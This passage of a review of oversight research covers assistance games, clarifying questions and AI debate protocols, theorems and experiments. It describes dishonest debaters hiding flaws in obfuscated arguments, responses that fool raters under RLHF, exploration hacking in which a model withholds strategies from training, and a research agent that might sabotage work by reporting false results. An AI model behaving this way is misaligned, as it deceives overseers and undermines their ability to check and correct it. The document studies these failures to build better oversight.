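| Human model | Prediction error | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
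| Imitation, alone | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, with assistant | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, both | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with assistant | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models that only maximise reward build too fast and predict people's actions badly. The imitation models predict single actions best but build too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead them into situations that the recordings don't cover. The piKL models predict slightly less accurately than the imitation models but build at about human speed, partly because the researchers chose the balance between search and imitation with that speed in mind.

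They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. This result is awkward for much of the theory of assistance, which assumes that people are rational or Boltzmann-rational. The one-round method and Myers and colleagues' theorem on effective empowerment both rely on one of these assumptions.

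Only one of these assistants later worked with real people, so the ranking is based on simulated humans. The piKL models also plan as though the assistant will do nothing. A real person who expects help might leave part of the roof for the assistant, or place a block mainly to show what they want, but these models would rarely plan to do either.

### Tests with real people

For comparison, the researchers built two assistants the way companies build language models. They pretrained the first to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated episodes with the plan removed. For the second, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the first to imitate an expert human assistant. With the best piKL model as the human, the pretrained assistant built 2.3 percent of the house, the fine-tuned one built 2.9 percent, and the one from the assistance game built 26 percent. The human needed 245 actions when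 working alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one, and 179 with the one from the assistance game.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions in varying order, without knowing which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

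Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the others at that height. Nobody had programmed this behavior, but if the network has learned that walls are usually level, one removed block is strong evidence that the others at that height should be removed too.

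The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 is large, but the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero had about 8 million steps of simulated practice. The researchers made an effort to improve the fine-tuned assistant by trying 540 settings, but more recordings might have narrowed the gap.

### What human ratings leave out

Most companies follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to produce responses that the second scores highly. RLHF can serve as a proxy for the Bayes-optimal assistant because people often prefer responses that help them, but it leaves out at least three parts of that ideal.

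In an assistance game, the assistant receives the true reward, which depends on what the person wants and not on what they think they got, so it earns nothing for only seeming to help. Under RLHF, a response that fools the rater earns the same reward as one that deserves the rating.

RLHF also does little to reward an assistant for tracking its uncertainty about the goal. In the parcel example, if one room now has a 70 percent probability of being the right one, delivering there immediately is worth 4 on average and asking is worth 8.5. If raters who know the right room prefer a correct delivery to a question, and a question to a wrong delivery, immediate delivery wins 70 percent of the comparisons. A model of their preferences would score it above asking, although asking is worth more than twice as much on average.

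Lastly, RLHF usually judges one response at a time, while an assistance game scores everything both players do until the game ends. An assistant that plans for the whole game can leave the person the parts they do best. Ellis and colleagues similarly complain that assistants trained by imitation or on an inferred reward often finish tasks themselves when they should hand over control.

The Minecraft study doesn't test these arguments about the objectives, because it stops at supervised fine-tuning and has no assistant trained with full RLHF. The paper's explanation is that raters would have to judge single Minecraft actions, the equivalent of single chat messages. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a rater can hardly say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The results therefore can't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

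A proposed way to train a language model with an assistance game is to take the goals from a data set of written tasks, have one language model play the user, and have another read the task and judge whether the assistant completed it. This would restore the assistant's uncertainty about the goal and the long horizon. But the simulated user and the judge would both be proxies, and an assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a rater's.

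### Language models that ask too little

Current language models tend to act before they know what the user wants. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He et al., 2026) tested 14 models with simulated users who started with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and became more specific during the conversation. Once a model decided to start work, the study checked whether it could pick the intended task from 15 candidates. On average, the models were right in 22 percent of shopping tasks, 28 percent of professional tasks and 32 percent of programming tasks. People in the same position were right 48 percent of the time.

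GPT-5.4 typically committed to an answer after one or two turns. But longer conversations alone were not enough. The small model Qwen3.5-9B took more than six turns and was right in 16 percent of the shopping tasks, compared with 13 percent for GPT-5.4. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and stronger models have appeared since, so current success rates may be higher. The study also doesn't show that RLHF is the cause.

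*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) brings the decision to ask closer to the assistance game. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists a few things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each meaning and estimates how good its response would be after hearing that answer. It asks if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting now. The parcel robot would ask, because asking scores 8.5 after the penalty and acting now scores 0.

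The first test of REVOIR used cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, because acting and being corrected can be as informative as asking. The other methods did not adjust this way, and giving a reasoning model more effort mostly made it ask fewer questions whether or not corrections were possible.

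REVOIR can undervalue a question, and so stop asking too soon, because it assumes that no further questions will follow. Suppose the parcel belongs in one of four equally likely rooms, each question rules out half of them, and the robot may also refuse the job, which is worth 0. After one question the robot would still be choosing between two rooms, which is also worth 0, so asking seems to be worth −1 and the robot refuses. Asking twice and then delivering is worth about 7.1. QMDP, by contrast, overvalues waiting because it assumes that all the uncertainty will disappear. All the users in these tests were language models, so how REVOIR would do with real people is unknown.

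## What debate can guarantee when debaters have limited computing power

The last of the four ideals is the verdict a person would reach after checking every step behind an answer. If an AI system drafts a long legal contract, for example, a lawyer could check every clause and then decide whether the contract does what the client wants. But training the system requires verdicts on many contracts, and no developer can pay lawyers to read all of them that closely. Debate is a proxy for that verdict. The lawyer judges only the narrow point on which two AI systems end up disagreeing.

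### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 treats debate as a game with alternating moves. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, Bob argues that it is no, and a polynomial-time algorithm H reads their statements and picks the winner. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is a statement" and ∀ means "for every statement". So Alice needs an opening x₀ that leaves her with a good reply to anything Bob might answer, and so on to the end. Formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. The theorem follows directly from this textbook fact.

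Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2^200 and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. The judge subtracts to get the number in the upper half. If Alice's total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 200 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In total, the judge has done about 200 subtractions and one primality test.

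Bob has a much harder job because he needs the correct count himself to know which half is wrong. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 2^100 steps (more than 10^30) to find it. The theorem doesn't account for the number of steps because it puts no limit on what the debaters can compute.

### Checking a million gates by reading 23 bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read.

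Suppose Alice claims that a circuit with 2^20 (about a million) gates outputs 0, and Bob disagrees. Each gate combines two bits into one, and everyone knows how the gates connect.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate where he thinks she made a mistake. Naming one of 2^20 gates takes 20 bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, Alice's value for that gate, and her values for its two inputs. That makes 23 bits.
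4. If the gate is an AND gate, both inputs are 1 and Alice wrote 0, the judge rules for Bob. Bob also wins if he names the output gate and Alice's value for it is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the output is 0, Alice can write the true values and Bob will find nothing to point to. If it is 1, she has to write a false value somewhere or admit that the output is 1.

This is a form of cross-examination, and it works because Alice commits to every value before she knows which one the judge will check. The idea comes from 2019 research at OpenAI, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The research studied how people can get correct answers from experts in fields they don't know themselves. When a debate is in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can use an ambiguous word and choose a convenient meaning later. If the debater is an AI system, the opponent can question a saved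 copy of it. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has reached, so it can't adapt its answers.

The same trick shortens other debates. If the judge would normally run a long computation on the debaters' statements, Alice can write out that computation too, and the judge then checks one gate of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE with the judge reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input length. Conversely, any problem that such a debate can decide is in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class that allows the algorithm a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length.

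No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has at most 2^ℓ positions that they could ever read. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge therefore has to read about 20 bits. Choosing the bits at random lowers that number by at most about three.

These results measure only how much the judge reads. Alice still has to write a million values, and Bob has to check them. That is feasible for one circuit, since both only need to evaluate each gate once. But for a hard problem in PSPACE, they would first have to play the original debate perfectly, which again requires unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't write out gate by gate. The results also don't include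 the time a person needs to make a value judgement. A lawyer might need an hour to decide whether one clause is fair, while checking an AND gate takes a moment.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered in debates between people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. To be accepted, judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

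At first, dishonest debaters got away with evasions and shifting definitions, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. Each debater now had to break an answer down into smaller claims. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke down in the same way. Whoever won the last round won the debate. This is called recursive debate, and the prime-counting example has the same structure.

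But dishonest debaters could still win with what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. The debater finds a related claim that is about 50 percent likely to be true even if their answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies their answer. They defend each of these two parts in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

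Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one claim is false, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. She can then split each claim in the same way with a new statement. Now exactly one of four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds, exactly one of 1,024 claims would be false.

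Bob knows that F is false, but he can only object that there is a mistake somewhere in the argument. If he and the judge check ten of the 1,024 claims at random, they have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. They would have to check 922 claims for a 90 percent chance, which is almost as much work as reading the whole argument.

The judge can't reject all arguments like this, because honest arguments can look similar. An honest debater may need a long chain of steps that all have to be correct, and a dishonest opponent can object that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, as is almost every step in the dishonest one.

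In a simpler example, a fast test shows that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge why nobody should expect him to find the factor. They could not find a similar explanation for the physics arguments. The experts sometimes distrusted an approach only because they expected from experience that it would get messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson.

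Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA contains the problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can check a written proof. It is probably much smaller than PSPACE, which they had hoped to cover. In practice, a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it.

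These experiments show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often the arguments would succeed, because Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the difficulty is an approximation error that more training would not remove, because honest debaters would have to solve problems that are intractable for them.

### Writing out the whole argument

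The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by not using recursion. It resembles the cross-examination of a circuit, except that some steps consult human judgement, which the paper models as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. Alice writes out the entire argument, Bob points to one step, and a person judges only that step.

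The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. If a person could check the full argument in T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions for the human judge stays constant as the argument gets longer. Alice can't hide a flaw among a thousand claims, because all the claims are already written down and Bob has time to check each one.

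People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she says its methods are flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75 percent. If Bob thinks this figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks a number of people only that question. Alice wins if about 75 percent agree.

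This version requires that small errors in these probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the condition with a constant K. If nobody's chance of answering yes changes by more than δ, the chance that the whole procedure ends in a yes may change by at most K × δ. A conclusion that depends on 10,000 separate judgements all being right can have a K of about 10,000. The protocol saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, and the square root is only 100 in this case.

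A constant number of questions can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol would ask people the disputed question about 20 million times, because the proof requires a very precise estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these numbers to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably ask the question far fewer times, with a weaker guarantee.

The main limitation is that a full argument must exist in a form a person could check, and Alice must write all of it down. This excludes cases where an AI system can answer correctly from patterns in its training data but has no step-by-step justification. The original theorem allowed exponentially long arguments, with the debaters exploring only one path through them. In the newer theorem, the argument can't be longer than the debaters can write. The debaters must also predict human answers accurately, and the theorem doesn't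 cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some kinds of question.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), explains that to meet this requirement, a system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The paper returns to recursive debate, which explores only part of the argument, but gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims down. Bob, the estimator, now only has to give reasonable probabilities instead of finding the flaw.

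The protocol has a parameter ρ, explained below, and works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The program draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for working out whether the claim is true from the answers to the subclaims.
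3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination and applies the rule, which gives 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If Alice said "too low", she receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse. On average, she gains only if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction she named.
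5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the claim for the next round, along with the probability Bob gave it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and this verdict takes the place of the draw.

The stakes are ρ times higher in each round than in the one before. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that requires ten subclaims to all be true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to pick one, and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and states that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then picks a subclaim, which Bob has given a probability of 0.9. If a person judges it next and Alice says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine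 times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

Alice could do better if she knew where the flaw was, because she could then pick a subclaim she knew to be true. But in the theorem, Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice, enough to run her strategy. If her choices reveal anything about where the flaw is, Bob can use it too.

### Soundness and completeness

The soundness theorem generalises this example. Let d be the number of times the debaters split a claim. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

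(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. The proof constructs Bob step by step. He starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test based on Alice's strategy can tell his probabilities from the true answers, he adjusts them to defeat that test. The proof shows that he runs out of tests after a limited number of adjustments. From then on, Alice can't exploit his mistakes, even though he still doesn't know the answers.

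Nobody could train Bob this way, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The theorem shows only that a fairly small Bob exists, and ordinary training would have to find him. How small he is depends on q, the number of subclaims per round. His size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. It also grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4096, so η must be smaller than that for the comparison to be meaningful, which puts 1/η² above 16 million.

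The completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough.

For example, suppose Alice's claim is true because two subclaims are both true, and ρ is 2. The stakes are 1/4 for the first reward, 1/2 for the comparison and 1 for the human verdict. Bob wrongly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 instead of 1, which lowers Alice's first reward by 0.4 × 1/4, or 0.1 on average. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, he contradicts his earlier answer by 0.4, and Alice gains 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. If he stays consistent with that answer, he has to give at least one subclaim a probability of 0.8 or less. Alice picks that subclaim, the person confirms that it is true, and Alice gains at least 0.2. Either way, Bob loses more from his lie than Alice does.

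Together, the theorems show that Alice does best by answering correctly if she must choose her strategy first and Bob can respond to it. This result holds on average across questions, so Alice may still get some wrong. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. A developer could check whether training has worked by looking at Alice's average reward, which stays below a known level if she often answers wrongly.

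### Stable and unstable arguments

The parameter ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If he picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of coming out wrong, while the conclusion is certain to come out wrong. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

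Arguments that need every subclaim to be true are much less stable. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent subclaims, the probability that they all hold is 0.37 when each has a probability of 0.99, and 0.90 when each has a probability of 0.999. Bob could therefore more than halve the probability of the conclusion by lowering each of his estimates by less than 0.01. To catch him, a person would have to distinguish claims that are 99 percent certain from claims that are 99.9 percent certain. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in their honest arguments about physics, which often required judges to be at least 99 percent confident in a single step, a requirement they called "probably unreasonable".

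When an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even if it is correct and Alice knows the answer to every subclaim. The protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, so it errs on the side of rejecting both. The protocol is still sound without stability, but some true answers lose. This is an approximation error, because a person who checked every step would have accepted those answers. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but a long mathematical proof may not have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

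Stability also affects how long training takes. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, ordinary recursive debate would need about 100,000 debates to catch a single hidden flaw once if Bob chose at random. With ρ = 4, training would get a useful signal after about 1,000 debates. If all ten subclaims have to be true, ρ is 10 and the advantage disappears.

A similar condition may make the second debater unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. Under classical theorems, a single untrusted system can prove any claim in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge, but this fails when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues show that a single system is enough if the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change, which again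 excludes conclusions that a single wrong answer could overturn. The judge can then spot-check the answers. If errors in 1 percent of them wouldn't change the conclusion, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 checks. That protocol assumes that the system can't break certain cryptographic methods.

### The error in the first version

Prover-estimator debate first appeared in a 2025 preprint whose main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are co-authors of the July 2026 version, found and corrected the error. The problem was in the definition of stability, which limited the effect of errors in conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected definition limits the effect of errors in marginal probabilities (the probability of a subclaim on its own).

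Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary, and Bob states that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the one. His marginal probability for each subclaim is 0.99, which is off by only 0.01, but his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false. His conditional probabilities are much further off, because he is certain that the last subclaim is false given that the first 99 are true.

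A definition that covers only small errors in conditional probabilities therefore excludes this case. But Alice can challenge Bob on only one subclaim at a time, and she would gain just 0.01 by doing so. The new definition includes the case and gives the argument a ρ of 100. Fewer arguments count as stable under the new definition, so the corrected theorem guarantees less for honest debaters than the original seemed to.

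The new definition is also equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure in complexity theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses this measure to design a newer protocol for debaters with limited computing power.

### Which training goals lead to correct answers

All of these theorems describe what good debaters could do. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues examined whether debaters would learn to do it. In their model, a Proposer and a Responder face a series of questions without knowing exactly how the judge decides. In each round, the Proposer suggests an answer, the two debate it, and the judge announces a verdict. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is wrong. The debaters learn only the verdict, never the right answer, and the judge can support a wrong answer if the debate was poor.

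Lechner and colleagues show that the obvious training goal, for each debater to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, guarantees very little. The Responder's worst case is a Proposer that always gives a correct answer with an irrefutable argument, so the Responder loses every debate whatever it does. By this standard, every strategy for the Responder is equally good, including always agreeing with the Proposer.

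In one constructed example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. The Proposer can choose between two arguments. One makes the judge announce the right answer, and the other makes the judge repeat whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, an agreeable Responder confirms it. The Proposer wins, so it has no reason to change, and it is wrong in every later round. A Proposer that picks its first answer and argument at random starts this way a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the pair makes at least 250 mistakes on average, although the Proposer loses at most 1.5 debates.

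A better goal for the Responder is to minimise regret, which here means the number of debates it lost but could have won. Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In the example, a Responder with no regret always contradicts the Proposer, which exposes wrong answers at once. The average number of mistakes then falls from at least 250 to at most 1.5.

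Low regret isn't always achievable, however. In another example, the right answer to most questions is obvious, but the Proposer can only guess which argument will convince the judge, so it loses half of these debates. A Proposer that minimises its worst-case regret therefore can't do better than losing half the time. It could also answer half of the easy questions wrongly and still count as optimal. Two debaters who cooperate to avoid mistakes would make at most one mistake.

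Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate deserves more attention. It is less clear how to do this, because nobody can count the mistakes and reward the debaters for keeping the number low. Cooperation would also remove the main safeguard in debate, each system's incentive to expose the other's errors.

Finally, Lechner and colleagues consider a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters would make with a perfect judge. In some problems, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, no matter who the debaters are. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, k wrong labels cause only about k extra mistakes over a long period. So if d is 10, a judge who is wrong in 1 percent of debates could leave the debaters wrong in about 10 percent, and more debates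 would not bring that rate down to 1 percent. They also describe a strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average.

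## Debate with real judges and trained debaters

Before applying a debate theorem to a trained model, a developer would have to show that training had produced good debaters and that the real judge was good enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what this would take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

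1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could win much more often by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, only a small fraction of the agent's answers are wrong.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because the developer keeps training the agent on debates about its current work.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim is about training error. A reward curve that has levelled off is weak evidence for it, because a model may avoid trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One possible check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't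 withholding strategies. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

The second claim covers the other two errors. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, M, that works out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. M is far too impractical to run, so it serves as the ideal objective. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers as M, which requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat. M's answers also have to be true. They might not be if judges share a bias, or if a debater uses the same word in different senses in different branches. M may also miss some truths that people know only from experience and can't argue for step by step.

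The judges in M are models that imitate people, so the safety case needs to limit both how often people make systematic errors in judgment and how often the models systematically depart from people's judgments. If each rate is at most 5 percent, the models are wrong about at most 10 percent of the claims they judge.

For the last two claims, Buhl and colleagues describe an agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out one research paper and is then reset. The developer uses the paper only if it survives several debates. If a flawed paper had a 10 percent chance of surviving each debate, and the debates were independent, one in a thousand flawed papers would survive three. Debates before the same judge are not independent, so more would survive in practice.

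Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind yet. Experiments have mostly addressed the narrower questions of whether a debate helps a judge decide correctly and whether training against that judge produces better answers.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images, in 2018. Two programs revealed pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest of the picture, which helped the judge classify it. Later researchers turned to reading comprehension. In the version that the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without having read it, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotations. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

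Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that debates of one or two turns failed to make judges significantly more accurate in 2022. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did, and a 2024 study found gains with language models, though smaller ones when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge checking arguments better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the first success in training debaters, also used stories hidden from the judge.

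### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues hid no information from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, stated whether it agreed. Both then made further speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

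The judges' scores are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution is 60.8 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because the F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

In the May 2026 paper, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gains were 14.0 and 15.7 points on the puzzles and 14.0 points on programming. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the programming gain was 7.3 points. The other two pairings showed no significant difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairings. The last column gives the score when the judge sees the solution but no speeches.

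| Debater / judge | Task | Debate | Debate without rebuttals | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
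| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes because debate did better than consultancy. In mathematics, though, every judge did worse with consultancy than when seeing the solution alone. Compared with seeing the solution alone (the last column), debate gained about 5 points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics and nothing for gpt-oss. The three original successes remain successes against either baseline.

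Two conditions separated the successes from the failures in the original five pairings. First, the critic had to recognise correct solutions better than the judge did when shown only the solution. In the two failures, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had done some checking itself in 67 to 82 percent of consultancies but only 16 to 31 percent of debates. In the successful pairings, judges checked at least 78 percent of the time in every format. Because there were only five pairings and the same two failed both conditions, nobody can tell which condition matters more.

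The June results cast some doubt on the second condition. On the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it recognised) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues concede that judges may mostly be accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. In the original successes, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict directly with similar results.

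That would be reasonable only if the critic were honest, and this experiment gave it no incentive to mislead, since it could agree with the proposer and no training rewarded it for winning. A commenter on the post objected that this was a more elaborate way of grading rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial.

Rebuttals added nothing, and in the original successes judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. However, these experiments didn't use the verdicts to train anything.

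### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did use the verdicts for training. They began with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's judgements determine another model's reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

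In the debate version, the same model plays two roles. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and the judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Alice and Bob can each reason privately before writing. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained another model using the true answers to set its reward.

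| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
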